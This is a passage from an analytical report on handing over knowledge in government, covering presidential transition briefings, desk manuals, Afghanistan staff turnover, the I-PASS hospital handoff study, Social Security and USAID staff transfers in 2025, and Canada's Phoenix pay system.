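The Memory Hole 2, a one-person website that publishes government records, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask dozens of agencies for their 2016 briefing materials. It lists materials from nine bodies, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Communications Commission. One of the nine, the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, released sets dated 1 November and 16 November, so it may have revised its briefing once it knew who had won the election.

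Another 14 bodies, including the Federal Reserve, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Drug Enforcement Administration, replied that they could find no such records or had not needed to create any. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission said that all its commissioners were in the middle of their terms and that no transition team had arranged to visit, so it had nobody to brief. There is no reason to think its work suffered.

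The releases show that nine briefing books existed, but not whether anybody on Trump's team opened one.

Four years later, Biden's team lost 20 of the 78 days between the election and the inauguration, about a quarter, waiting for formal recognition. Judging by the requests the Department of Homeland Security logged, they were still keen to see documents. The former civil servants among them probably coped better with the lost weeks than complete newcomers would have.

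### 2024–25: a team with its own plans

In 2024, the agencies were ready and the winner was clear, but the review teams only began to arrive in mid-December, about when they usually finish. Trump's team had signed its access agreement with the Biden White House on 26 November, three weeks after the election and eight weeks after the target date in the law. Defense One (2024) reported that Susie Wiles, his incoming chief of staff, said the agreement would allow "landing teams" to go to every department and agency.

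The fullest account so far is *The 2024-25 Presidential Transition* by Monti, Blachman and Haddad (2025). They work for the Partnership for Public Service, which has long campaigned for early and formal transitions, so they might be expected to disapprove of this one. But they drew on the views of members of Trump's team as well as Biden's staff, planners for Kamala Harris and career officials. GAO does not appear to have published a review of this transition.

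They estimate that the late start deprived the Trump team of about six weeks of work with the agencies. It also limited what the agencies could share. The team did not sign an agreement with the Justice Department until 4 December, so the FBI could not begin background checks before then, and members without a security clearance could not attend classified briefings. The team never signed the agreement with the General Services Administration that would have given it government email addresses, so officials received messages from several private domains. Some came from people unconnected to the transition, and officials had to work out which were genuine before replying. A few people who were not on the official list also went to agencies and asked for access.

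Briefing books were of little use to the Trump team if it couldn't safely receive them, but it also needed them less than most incoming teams did. Many of its members had served in Trump's first administration, often at the agencies they were now reviewing. Career officials told the Partnership that these reviewers generally understood how the agencies worked and frequently asked "second-order questions", the kind people ask once they know the basics.

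The team also had plans from three outside organisations, the America First Policy Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for Renewing America, which had spent years preparing for a second Trump term. The America First Policy Institute wrote action plans on many subjects and passed them to the transition team, often to the same people who had written them. By May 2025, at least 73 of its former staff worked in the administration.

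This helped Trump issue executive orders at a record rate in his first weeks, which would have been difficult if his staff had begun by reading the agencies' binders. Monti and colleagues point out a likely drawback, which is that plans written without current officials' help can have blind spots. A think tank could draft an order to reform disaster relief without knowing that the inspection contract was about to expire. However, Monti and colleagues do not connect any particular mistake to an unread briefing.

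The new administration also disrupted the agencies' plans for career officials to fill in after the inauguration. In many cases, Trump's acting appointees reassigned senior career executives within days, leaving people in roles they had not expected or prepared for. The law bars such involuntary moves for 120 days after a new agency head takes office, but the government's personnel office does not count an acting head as a new appointment.

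If the claims office's agency had spent the autumn training a deputy to stand in for the assistant secretary, that deputy might have been running a different programme by February. The agency would still have had the briefing book, but it would have lost one of the people who could explain it. More staff changes followed that year.

### What senior officials thought of the briefings

Jonathan Breul, who worked for the federal government for 32 years and wrote briefing books himself, told Nextgov in 2008 that they can contain so much detail that "you actually feel numb" by the end. He was promoting an alternative at the time, a set of short memos on how to get things done in Washington, but his complaint is plausible. When writing the memos, he and his co-authors argued over which subjects mattered most and often struggled to be both practical and frank.

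A larger survey from the same autumn suggests that agencies were also writing about the wrong things. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Agencies in Transition* (2009) reports the views of the Senior Executive Service, the career managers who work directly below political appointees. The Academy sent an online questionnaire to 4,799 of them in 40 agencies between 29 September and 24 October 2008. It received 1,116 replies (23%) and then held four focus groups with 15 people in total.

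The executives thought appointees most needed to understand the organisation, the outside groups with a stake in its work, and Congress. But their agencies were concentrating on the more traditional subjects of budgets, legal mandates and major risks.

| What the executives were asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Their agency was compiling information on outside groups for the appointees | 42% |
| They had mapped the relevant congressional committees and members | 38% |
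| Their agency was examining its programmes in light of the next president's agenda | 36% |
| They did not know of any transition work in their agency | About 20% |
| They had received no training in working with political appointees | 78% |
| They ranked slow Senate confirmations as the first or second greatest challenge | 50% |

More than three-quarters of the executives did not reply, and those who did may have taken more interest in the transition than the rest. If so, the share who knew nothing about it could have been even higher across the service. The survey also closed before the election, so some agencies may have filled these gaps later. For the same reason, it could not measure whether anyone found the agencies' preparations useful.

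One executive in a focus group said the "natural tendency" of appointees was to throw away the old playbook and bring in their own, so career staff had a duty to explain the main issues "in digestible amounts". The Academy similarly advised executives to tell new leaders what they need to know without overwhelming them, and to be ready to discuss matters beyond the briefing book. Breul sat on the panel that oversaw the study, so this is not quite independent support for his view.

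Appointees might judge the books differently, since they have to read them. The Academy cites a November 2008 survey of Senate-confirmed appointees on the importance of treating career staff as partners, but it gives no rating of the briefing materials. A useful survey would ask appointees about particular decisions, because an official who remembers the book as "very helpful" may only be remembering the kindness of the people who wrote it.

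### Does an unread briefing mean a failed handover?

Past transitions give reason to be careful about concluding that things went wrong because newcomers ignored their briefings.

New leaders may know the old policy and reject it on purpose. In his first ten days, Obama signed nine executive orders and ten memoranda, including a review of policy on the detainees at Guantánamo Bay. He surely knew Bush's views on the subject, but voters had just chosen a president who disagreed with Bush, and a good transition had to let him act on his own views.

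The work may also continue whether or not the leaders read their briefings. The executives in the Academy's survey saw it as their job to keep their agencies' core business going while the political posts were empty, and in 2009 most of those posts stayed empty for months. The claims office would have kept deciding claims throughout, so its figures would have been the same however good or bad the briefing book was.

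Suppose a new assistant secretary lets an inspection contract lapse in February, even though the agency's briefing book included a warning about the deadline, and claims begin to pile up. Several kinds of records would help an investigator find out what happened.

| Possible explanation | What the investigator might find |
|---|---|
| She never read the warning | No request for the book, and emails in March that show surprise about the deadline |
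| She read it and wanted the contract to end | A memo, dated before 15 February, that gives her reasons and accepts some delay |
| She read it but could not act | A draft extension waiting for the signature of somebody who had not yet taken office |
| She relied on the staff to deal with it | A meeting at which the director of claims said that the extension was in hand |

Only the first explanation suggests that reading the book would have made a difference, and even then a phone call from the director might have worked better. Agencies routinely create most of these records already, but they would need to keep them together and note who received which version of the briefing, and when.

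Comparing the agencies that received a review team in 2016 with those that did not would be of limited help, because the second group included commissions whose leaders were staying. Those commissions would probably have had a calm year with or without a review team.

A better comparison would come from within a single large department, where dozens of appointees arrive over several months. The department could give a randomly chosen half the full binder and the others a two-page paper with the same deadlines. After 30 days, it could ask everyone which decisions were due next, who had to approve them and what would happen if nobody acted. It could then check how many of those decisions they had made on time. The same career staff would help both groups, so any difference would probably be due to the documents. There might well be no difference, in which case the department could stop printing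 the full binder.

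## Desk manuals and the handover of a single post

When a member of the claims office's staff leaves, the successor has to do the work personally, so a desk manual must explain tasks that a briefing book only needs to mention. How much a newcomer can learn from the manual depends on what its author wrote down and whether the author is still available to answer questions.

### What goes into a desk manual

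Suppose the claims office has a payments officer, who sends approved claims to the Treasury every week. The officer's manual might have six parts.

| Part | Why a newcomer needs it | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring tasks, with dates | To start work before a deadline has passed | Payment file every Thursday; accounts check on the last working day of the month; audit sample in October |
| Procedures | To do each task correctly | Step-by-step instructions for the payment file |
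| Contacts | To know who can help with what | The Treasury's payments desk deals with rejected files; the claims system's technicians deal with missing ones |
| Open matters | To finish what the last person started | The bank returned two payments on 12 June, and we are waiting for new account details |
| Access to systems | To be able to log in | Claims system and Treasury portal, with separate accounts |
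| Known exceptions | To recognise a case that the usual steps don't fit | People living in shelters may have no postal address, so check with the shelter before sending a cheque |

The South Carolina Department of Administration's *Knowledge Management Guide*, updated in February 2026, adds that each document should name the person responsible for it and give the dates it was written and last changed, which helps readers decide whether to trust a procedure. The guide also distinguishes knowledge that staff can easily write down, such as a procedure that works nearly every time, from knowledge they gain through experience and may need only occasionally. The exceptions in the last row are mostly of the second kind. They are hard to collect because an officer who has handled them for ten years may no longer notice that they are exceptions.

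It helps to start writing early. USAID Learning Lab's *Help! One of My Colleagues is Leaving* offers staff one template for a tracker to update throughout their time in a post and another for a shorter handover note when departure is close. Someone who leaves in June and writes everything in the last fortnight will probably remember the two returned payments but could easily forget the October audit. The designers revised both templates after USAID staff commented on them, but those comments reflect what the writers of handover notes wanted and are not evidence of how their successors got on.

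### One task, written two ways

A hurried payments officer might describe the weekly file like this:

> Every Thursday, run the payment report, check it and send it to the Treasury. Contact IT if there are any problems.

This is accurate, and a colleague who had sent the file before could probably manage with it. A newcomer would not know which report to run, what to check it against or how late on Thursday is too late. A more useful entry might read:

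> Send the weekly payment file every Thursday by 3 p.m. If it is late, up to 4,000 people wait another week for their money.
>
> 1. After 10 a.m., open Reports in the claims system and choose "Approved, unpaid". Set the dates from last Thursday to yesterday.
> 2. Compare the total with the director's weekly summary. They should match exactly. If they don't, an examiner has probably reopened a claim after approving it. Filter for "reopened" and take those claims out.
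> 3. Hold any payment above $100,000 until the director has signed for it.
> 4. Upload the file to the Treasury portal. A receipt number should appear within 20 minutes. If it doesn't, phone the payments desk. Never upload the file again without asking them, because last March that paid 300 people twice.
>
> Ask for a portal account on your first day, because it takes ten working days. The deputy director can upload the file until then.
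>
> The payments officer wrote these steps on 2 June. Someone who had never done the task last followed them on 4 September.

The second version might take an hour to write. Its main advantage is that the reader can tell whether each step has worked and what to do if it hasn't. The warning about a second upload is especially useful, since a sensible newcomer who saw no receipt might well try again.

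The last line of the entry is less common than it should be. The South Carolina guide recommends that a manager or co-worker review each procedure. Such a review should catch an incorrect step but, like the claims director's check of the continuity plan, it could easily overlook a missing one. A newcomer who tries the task will get stuck where the step is missing.

Better writing cannot solve the problem described in the note on access. A portal account takes ten working days to get, but the claims office can stop for only five. If the deputy director and the payments officer left together, the newcomer could understand every step and still be unable to send the file, so the office needs a third person with an account.

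The payment file is also fairly easy to describe because each step has a right answer. Deciding whether flood or neglect damaged a wall is harder to describe. An examiner could write down the rule and add a dozen old claims with the reasons for each decision, and this would help a lot. But the next claim will be different, and the newcomer will want to ask somebody about it.

### Why so few people leave a good one

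The South Carolina guide lists several reasons staff may not write a good manual, starting with lack of time. Some employees also guard what they know because they think it gives them power or protects their jobs. Others suspect that the agency wants the information to make them easier to dismiss. The guide suggests explaining the benefits, rewarding people who share their knowledge and including the task in performance reviews. Reviews would probably produce more manuals, but an employee worried about being replaced could satisfy the manager with a two-sentence version.

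Many employers don't formally ask departing staff to pass on their knowledge. PSHRA's *Passing it On* (2023), an article from an association of public-sector personnel managers, reports a 2021 survey of 119 risk managers in public and private organisations and another of 200 people who had retired in the previous five years. Only about one in three of the retirees said an employer had formally asked them. Among the risk managers who worked in government, 63% called their organisation's methods for passing on knowledge "minimally effective" and another 21% "somewhat effective". The public-sector respondents' three most common approaches were shadowing an experienced worker, classroom training and doing nothing.

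The article doesn't give the number of people behind the government figures, but the percentages would fit a group of only 19. The risk managers also gave their opinion of the methods, and nobody measured how well successors performed. The retirees' answer is more reliable because people can usually remember whether their employer asked them for something. The retirees thought more time and a more formal process would help.

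Better software doesn't seem to be enough. O'Donohue (2016), in *Using a Knowledge Management Approach to Support Effective Succession Planning*, tried out a shared wiki with 16 middle managers in the Irish Civil Service. She concluded that technology was no longer a major obstacle, but a wiki needed a clear purpose and continual updating, and people mattered most. Her trial assessed the wiki as a place to keep and share knowledge. It didn't test whether a newcomer could use it to do one of the managers' jobs.

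The South Carolina guide recommends electronic manuals over paper ones because paper manuals are hard to update and nobody can be sure who has the latest copy. That is good advice for an ordinary resignation, but in an emergency the network might be down. The payments officer could deal with both problems by keeping the master copy online and putting a dated printout in the safe after each revision.

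### Working side by side

An office can bring in the successor before the old holder leaves instead of trying to write everything down. The National Academies' *Detailed Results for Question 1*, part of a survey of state transport agencies, shows how much their practices varied.

| State | What the transport agency did |
|---|---|
| Ohio | Tried to overlap a retiring employee and the successor for one to six months, depending on the post |
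| Nevada | Overlapped a few posts, usually for no more than three months |
| Vermont | Employed two people at once in certain key posts |
| Tennessee | Could rehire a recent retiree for up to 120 working days to train the successor |
| Virginia | Left it to managers, who might arrange an interview, a written account, shadowing or nothing |
| Michigan | Rarely tried to capture the knowledge |

An overlap is expensive because the agency pays two people for one job. It works best if the newcomer does more than watch. Soldiers who take over from another unit often use a "left-seat, right-seat ride", in which they first watch the old team work and then do the work while the old team watches. In navies, an officer taking over the watch on a ship formally ends the handover by saying "I relieve you", so that the crew knows who is in charge.

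The payments officer could do the same over a month. The newcomer would watch two Thursday files go out, then send the next two while the officer sat nearby and said as little as possible. Whenever the newcomer asked a question, the officer could add the answer to the manual. The newcomer would take over on an agreed date, and the Treasury would know whom to call from then on.

That month would include four payment files and one monthly accounts check, but not the October audit. The newcomer would therefore learn the most common tasks from both the manual and practice, but the rarest from the manual alone. Offices should probably write up the rare tasks first, although the common ones are easier to think of.

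McCallum, Branderhorst and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL)*, describe an extreme version of this problem. Staff at the laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, perform some hazardous operations only once in a generation. The people who did the job last time may have retired, the documents may be missing and the old drawings may be wrong. An overlap between the outgoing and incoming employees cannot help if neither has seen the work done.

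McCallum and colleagues held about 70 interviews, including with recent recruits, staff who had just changed jobs and long-serving managers, and then met groups of senior managers. They found good habits in some departments but no common approach across the laboratory. Overlaps between outgoing and incoming staff were inconsistent, and most posts had no adequate succession plan. New staff often had to work out for themselves what their job involved. The more senior the post, the less likely anyone was to pass on knowledge to the person who took it.

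McCallum and colleagues report one encouraging result for written handovers. Some departing leaders who could not be there to help their successors wrote memos on the job's unwritten expectations, important relationships, likely mistakes and a few practical tips. The successors called the memos invaluable and were still consulting them months or even years later. This continued use is better evidence than the praise, since people rarely return to a useless document for years. But the result comes from a small, unspecified number of experienced leaders with staff under them, and there were no figures on whether these successors did their jobs better than leaders who received no memo.

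To preserve some of the benefits of conversation after the predecessor has gone, the Government of British Columbia's *Capturing and transferring knowledge in the knowledge transfer process* suggests, as one option, filming interviews with a departing leader and showing them to the successor in stages, on the first day and after one, two and three months. A newcomer who doesn't yet know what a Treasury receipt is will get little from a talk about disputed payments, but may find it very useful in the third month. The film still won't include answers to questions the interviewer didn't think to ask.

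### A new team every year in Afghanistan

The American effort to rebuild Afghanistan shows what can happen when thousands of people change jobs every year without proper handovers. John Sopko, the special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction (SIGAR), whose office audited the work, told Congress that most military and civilian staff left after a year or less (Sopko, 2020). He called the result an "annual lobotomy". He said that about 80% of the embassy's staff left each summer, according to the Washington Examiner's *War auditor compares Afghan policy to ‘lobotomy’* (2020).

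The United States had the same problem in Vietnam. In a speech at the Army War College, SIGAR (2018) quoted John Paul Vann, an early adviser there, who said of the army's 12 years in the country, "We have one year’s experience twelve times over."

SIGAR's *Staffing the Mission* (2024) reports that in 2013, new arrivals at the command responsible for developing the Afghan forces asked for $195.2 million for specialised cargo trucks, unaware that the White House had already approved an identical request from their predecessors. They bought the trucks, although the Afghan government didn't need them. Three years later, another new group asked for ammunition that the previous one had decided was unnecessary.

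A list of open and rejected orders, the simplest part of any desk manual, could have prevented both mistakes. But the team that bought the trucks was under pressure to spend its money quickly and might not have read the list.

Other things lost in a handover were harder to write down. An official supervising a contract could need three or four months of a one-year tour to learn its details. One contractor had three successive supervisors who each wanted something different, and its monthly reports ranged from three pages to more than 1,000. Military advisers usually needed several months to win the trust of the Afghan officers they worked with, and they could not have passed that trust on to their successors in a file.

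Handovers were weak throughout. As late as 2017, the US military had no established way to give departing staff time to hand over their work, and police advisers often had little or no contact with their predecessors or successors. Some therefore contradicted the advice their predecessors had given the Afghans. The Army Times' *Why 20 years wasn't enough to train the Afghan army to win* (2023) reports that many trainers also arrived with little or no training for the job, so even a good handover might not have been enough.

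Some newcomers had information and didn't use it. A defence contractor told SIGAR that incoming units received some instruction in earlier procedures but often wanted to "do it their own way". NATO's headquarters in Kabul had a few civilian advisers who had been there for seven years or more, but security analyst Jonathan Schroden said nobody listened to them. New commanders had a year or two to show results and saw the advisers' warnings as pessimism. The new presidents' staff who ignored their predecessors' advice had similar reasons.

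SIGAR recommends that agencies consider requiring departing staff to write detailed exit memos for a searchable database, and requiring their replacements to read them. USAID already had a process for such memos but did not make them compulsory. The proposal is cheap and sensible, but SIGAR supports it with accounts of what went wrong without memos, and does not compare teams that received them with teams that did not. Its evidence comes from interviews with more than 30 people, most of them anonymous, and from documents and earlier investigations. This evidence cannot separate the effect of poor handovers from the effects of poor training, danger and unrealistic goals. SIGAR also warns that fixing only one of the staffing problems would "simply change the point of failure".

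### What hospitals measured

Hospital doctors hand over patients so often that researchers can count the errors before and after a change in method. The best-known study of this kind is I-PASS. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) followed children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, where residents, qualified doctors still training in a specialty, handed over the patients.

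I-PASS stands for the five things a handover should include: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. The outgoing doctor covers the first four, including what might go wrong and how to respond, and the incoming doctor then repeats the main points back. The hospitals expected both a written handover and a conversation for every patient.

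At each hospital, the researchers recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing the new method, and recorded errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first period. They reviewed 10,740 admissions in total.

| Measure | Before | After | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 | Yes, down 23% |
| Preventable harm to patients, per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 | Yes, down 30% |
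| Harm that nobody could have prevented, per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 | No |
| Errors of diagnosis per 100 admissions | 3.3 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Medication errors per 100 admissions | 12.0 | 11.1 | No |
| Minutes of conversation per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 | No |

These are large improvements for a conversation that took no longer than before. The study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old methods, so something else could have reduced the errors. But the rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed, as one would expect if the new handovers had caused the drop in errors. The nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in, which might have influenced them, though the two doctors who classified each incident did not know which period it came from.

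The results also varied by hospital. Written and spoken handovers became more complete at all nine, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one of the others, they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though this could have been chance. Starmer and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they suggest that some hospitals may have applied the method inconsistently or counted errors differently, or that the study may have been too small to detect an improvement at every site.

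The study cannot show how much of the benefit came from the written part, because the hospitals introduced the new format together with a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play, a computer course, training for senior doctors, observation with feedback, and a publicity campaign with its own logo and posters. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell which of these were essential. To find out, a hospital could give some wards only the written form and others the form, the training and the conversation.

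One part of the method clearly needs two people. When the incoming doctor repeats the main points back, the outgoing one can correct a misunderstanding at once. A newcomer who reads a desk manual alone may misread step 2 and not discover the mistake until the Treasury calls about it.

The doctors who took over also knew how to treat children already, and only the patients were new to them. The nearest equivalent in the claims office is one examiner passing a half-finished claim to another. I-PASS is good evidence that a fixed structure helps in that situation, and an office could adopt its five headings for open matters right away. It is much weaker evidence that a document can teach someone the job, because even a perfect handover sheet would not have helped a person who had never treated a sick child.

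## What happens when newcomers take over a documented function

Governments seldom ask a large group of people to start an unfamiliar job at once, though staff cuts and reorganisations sometimes cause this. In 2025 the US Social Security Administration sent headquarters staff to process claims, and the State Department took over aid programmes from USAID. Canada had moved much of its federal pay work to newly recruited staff about a decade earlier. All three functions had extensive written rules, so these cases give some idea of how well newcomers can work from them.

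### What trainees cost their colleagues

State agencies called Disability Determination Services decide whether applicants for Social Security disability benefits are medically disabled. Their examiners have detailed written instructions, but new ones still need training, mentoring and time to become proficient, according to the *DDS Staffing Policy Brief* (2025). The mentors are experienced examiners, who decide fewer cases while they teach.

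Social Security's actuaries tried to measure how much work is lost when experienced staff have to train newcomers. The state agencies had about as many examiners in 2021 as in 2018 but decided 20% fewer cases. The actuaries attributed the drop to teaching duties, which left 21% fewer fully trained examiners working on cases. The two percentages are suspiciously close, and the pandemic may also have slowed decisions in 2021. But the explanation is plausible, and the effect can be large even when most of the staff stay.

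Suppose newcomers replace 12 of the 60 examiners (20%) in the claims office. If the newcomers cannot decide claims yet and each takes up half of one colleague's day, the office's output will fall by 30%, from 1,200 claims a day to 840.

The burden varies widely between agencies. In a 2022 survey of the state agencies, the share of examiners with less than two years in the job ranged from 4.2% to 82%. An agency at the top of that range would have few experienced examiners to teach the new ones. Turnover is also a long-standing problem. For GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2004), auditors surveyed 52 of the 54 directors of these agencies, and nearly two-thirds said that turnover had increased training costs and claims processing times. Examiners were leaving at about twice the rate of federal employees who did similar work.

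The agencies took their best examiners off cases to teach recruits, which suggests that a login and the manual were not enough. They may teach partly out of habit, but doing so leaves less time for cases in offices that already have a backlog.

### Social Security's reassignments in 2025

In early 2025, as the Trump administration's cuts reduced its workforce, the Social Security Administration asked its remaining support staff to move to front-line jobs. Employees had until 14 March to volunteer for a field office, call centre, processing centre or hearing office. By May, the agency reported that 2,259 people had volunteered, 1,675 of them were eligible and 1,062 had accepted a move. The agency promised them the necessary training.

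The total had reached 2,000 by June, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a think tank critical of the cuts. The center reported that former IT help desk staff would help decide disability claims and that personnel specialists would have to master the benefit rules. It predicted that they would learn slowly.

There is only thin evidence of what happened next. The Japan Times (2025) reported in April that lawyers and statisticians from headquarters were replacing veteran claims processors whom the administration had fired or paid to leave. Two unnamed people familiar with the situation said most of the new arrivals didn't know how to do the job and claimants were waiting longer as a result. An official replied that the reassigned employees "have vast knowledge about our programs and services".

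Both accounts could be true. A statistician may know how many people receive a benefit, and why the number is rising, without having worked out what one widow is owed. Settling the matter would require the number of claims each newcomer completed and the number they got wrong, but Social Security does not appear to have published either.

There is better data on the agency's telephone service, but fewer of the people involved were real newcomers. In July 2025 Social Security moved 500 customer service representatives from its field offices to its national phone line, and within days the number rose to 1,000. Government Executive (2025) reported that the representatives were given no choice or notice. The transfer increased the number of phone agents by 25%, according to The Washington Post's *Social Security pulls field office staff to answer overwhelmed phone line* (2025), which implies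 there were about 4,000 before.

The average caller's wait fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to seven later in the fiscal year, according to the Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, a press release about an independent audit of the figures. The extra agents probably helped, though the improvement may have started before the July transfer. Waiting times also don't measure whether callers got the right answer.

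But these agents had spent their careers answering the same public's questions about the same benefits, so their new work was much like their old work. Their success is evidence about the effect of extra staff, but we can learn little from it about whether an outsider could have answered the calls from a manual.

The staff reassigned to the phone line came from the field offices. Jessica LaPointe, whose union represents field office workers, called this "robbing Peter to pay Paul" and said it disproved the commissioner's view that AI or other technology could make up for missing staff. The agency called the reassignments a sign of progress. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026) later argued that shortening phone waits had set back other work. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the agency's staff fell by more than 10% in each of 40 states and in Washington, D.C., and some offices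 were so short-staffed that they closed to visitors for hours or even weeks.

The agency later moved more staff to the phones, this time including people from finance and technology. They received only hours of training, according to Briefly's *Social Security is directing employees who normally process benefits to answer phones*, though Briefly summarises other outlets' stories. If that is right, this would be a much better test of newcomers than the July transfer, and it would be worth knowing how many of their callers had to ring again.

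### USAID's programmes move to the State Department

The Trump administration announced in February 2025 that the State Department would take over part of USAID's work, and the transfer took effect on 1 July. In the meantime, the government fired well over 10,000 people, according to Reuters (Lewis, 2026). So the State Department needed to learn about USAID's grants and contracts just as most of the people who understood them were leaving.

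The fullest account is the State Department inspector general's *Evaluation of the Department of State's Administration of Foreign Assistance Programs* (2026). By September 2025 the department was responsible for 1,504 USAID awards, mostly grants and contracts, in more than 100 countries. The government had committed $51.5 billion to them and had yet to pay out about $10 billion of it.

The department took some time to work out what it had inherited. Its list of awards began as a spreadsheet, which grew from 973 entries in June to 1,388 in July and 1,709 in August, before some awards expired. A new "AI-driven" data tool combined records from USAID's old systems and the department's own, but in September it showed no responsible bureau for 113 awards worth about $907 million. It also sorted awards into categories such as "Expired at State" and "Expired at USAID" without defining them. A newcomer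 could hardly look up the instructions for an award without knowing whether it was still running or which bureau was responsible for it.

The inspectors sent a questionnaire to 20 bureaus and offices, and 16 replied. Five had never managed foreign aid. The European bureau had helped decide where money should go, but had left others to manage the awards. The global health bureau received nearly two-thirds of the money. It had long overseen health programmes, but other agencies, including USAID, had administered most of the funds.

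The department approved 838 new posts, of which 537 were for staff hired locally overseas. Twelve of the bureaus that answered the questionnaire had asked for 1,676 posts in total and got 759. The Africa bureau had asked for 732 people to handle 367 awards and received 232. Offices that expect a cut may ask for more people than they need, so these gaps may overstate the shortage, but the Africa bureau would have been short-staffed even if it had needed somewhat fewer people than it requested.

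USAID documented its policies on contracts and grants in its Automated Directives System, and its awards cited them. But the State Department had its own regulations on the same subjects. Once an award moved, somebody had to replace the references to USAID's rules with references to the department's, and until then officials could not be sure which set applied. When the inspectors asked which regulations the bureaus were following, the answers varied. They also asked whether the terms of the awards would have to change. Four offices said yes, four said no, and the other eight did not know or did not answer.

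Guidance on this point arrived slowly. A guidebook issued in September 2025 gave staff until 14 October to update the awards, but that date fell during a government shutdown. Some awards still had the old terms in December. The department then published formal guidance with a new deadline of 30 January 2026, seven months after the transfer. By then, at least 792 of the 1,504 awards had passed their scheduled end dates, 153 of them before the transfer.

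Some bureaus were better prepared than others. Officials from the European bureau met two USAID bureaus before the handover to learn from them, and ten of the 16 offices sent staff to the department's general training. In August the Africa bureau, which had more awards than any other, was still asking for training in USAID's rules. Two offices said their staff could not get into the computer systems they needed, and another two did not know whether theirs could.

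The inspectors concluded that all this had harmed the department's ability to manage the awards "effectively and efficiently". They blamed poor preparation, and noted that in May 2025 they had recommended checking whether the department had enough people, writing a plan for the transfer and working out what staff it would need. The department had not finished any of the three by July 2026. The inspectors' explanation is reasonable, though they have an interest in showing that the department should have followed their advice.

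The evaluation does not measure the harm. It contains no count of late payments, missed inspections or projects that stopped because nobody knew how to renew them. The inspectors relied on interviews, a questionnaire and award records, and they did not review every award's file.

Iraq is a small example of what could go wrong. Five USAID programmes worth $27 million moved to the department there, and the embassy recruited three specialists to manage them. According to USAID OIG's *Operation Inherent Resolve Lead Inspector General Quarterly Report to Congress*, outside monitors began fieldwork on some transferred awards in December. Four of the five programmes ended on 31 December.

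### Canada's new pay centre

Canada's experience is more useful because somebody counted the output. Until 2012, each federal department employed its own pay advisers, who processed employees' pay, answered their questions and corrected mistakes. The government then started to abolish about 1,200 of these posts in 46 departments and gave the work to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, with 460 advisers and 90 support staff. Politicians chose the town partly to replace jobs it was losing when a federal firearms office closed.

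Many of the experienced advisers did not want to move. By September 2013 the centre had hired 343 people, and 264 of them (77%) were new to the public service, according to Public Works and Government Services Canada (2013). Some may have run payrolls elsewhere, but they would not have known the government's rules, of which there were more than 80,000.

The government had hoped that a single centre would be more efficient. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reports that before the move, each adviser handled the pay files of 184 employees on average. The department in charge expected this to rise to 200 at Miramichi. In July 2015, six months after the centre had finished hiring, each adviser could manage only about 150. The centre could therefore handle 69,000 files, but it had already received 92,000.

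The advisers were still using the old pay software at that point, so the new system can't have caused the fall of about 18%. The auditors attributed the fall largely to a lack of training and experience.

This is the closest thing to a measured effect of replacing experienced staff in any of the three transfers, and it also gives some idea of how long newcomers need. By July 2015, the first recruits had been processing pay for three years and the last for at least six months, yet the centre had not caught up with the offices it replaced. The comparison is imperfect because the advisers now worked far from the departments whose employees they paid, which might have slowed down even experienced staff. The auditors also offered their explanation as a judgement, since they had not examined the move in detail.

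A fall of 18% would reduce the claims office's decisions from 1,200 a day to about 980. The backlog would grow by some 220 claims a day and reach 6,000 after 27 working days, as many as if the office had shut for five full days, the agency's limit. Because the office would have stayed open, nobody would have declared an emergency.

It's less clear how much the written instructions contributed. The old system depended on the specialised knowledge of staff who often left, according to *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, an independent review the government commissioned from the consulting firm Goss Gilroy. That suggests much of the method was never written down. But no one seems to have compared what the departing advisers knew with what their manuals contained.

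### The same people, with new software

In February and April 2016, the government replaced the old software with a new system called Phoenix, which was supposed to automate many of the tasks that advisers had done by hand. The government now expected each adviser to handle 400 files, and it sent the centre the other 92,000 files from the 46 departments.

The Phoenix pay software couldn't do several pay tasks. To stay within budget, the executives in charge had removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including processing back pay for people who had filled in for their bosses. They had also cancelled a trial in one department because the software had serious defects and there was no time to reschedule. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) describes what happened to the pay centre's backlog.

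| Date | Pay requests outstanding | Employees waiting | Stage of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2015 | 41,774 | 15,480 | The centre has finished hiring |
| 31 January 2016 | 95,589 | 35,912 | Advisers still use the old software |
| 30 April 2016 | 206,223 | 72,182 | All departments have moved to Phoenix |
| 30 June 2017 | 494,534 | 152,517 | Phoenix has run for over a year |

The backlog was growing by about 4,500 requests a month in the year before the launch, partly because departments were still sending their files to Miramichi. Over the next 17 months it grew by about 23,500 a month. By June 2017, the government owed 51,000 employees a total of $228 million, and another 59,000 had received $295 million too much.

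Advisers had instructions for Phoenix, but the 2018 audit describes the training material and procedures as "generic, incomplete". Staff learned from presentations instead of practising on a demonstration copy of the software. People involved told Goss Gilroy that the full user manual was not ready until after the launch. Some procedures did not exist, including the one for employees who take unpaid leave and spread the loss of income over a year. Advisers around the country guessed how to enter this leave, often wrongly, which led to more errors in people's pay.

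This is the clearest example in the three transfers of a missing page causing harm. Trying to enter this type of leave even once before the launch would have exposed the gap.

The project also had a contingency plan, completed less than two weeks before the launch. Most of it dealt with what to do if Phoenix stopped working. Phoenix kept working but paid people the wrong amounts, a situation the plan did not cover. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, the government would have kept using Phoenix while fixing the problem. The plan did not assign the necessary tasks to anyone, and nobody tested it. Other departments received it less than a week before the launch, with a template and a request to write their own plans.

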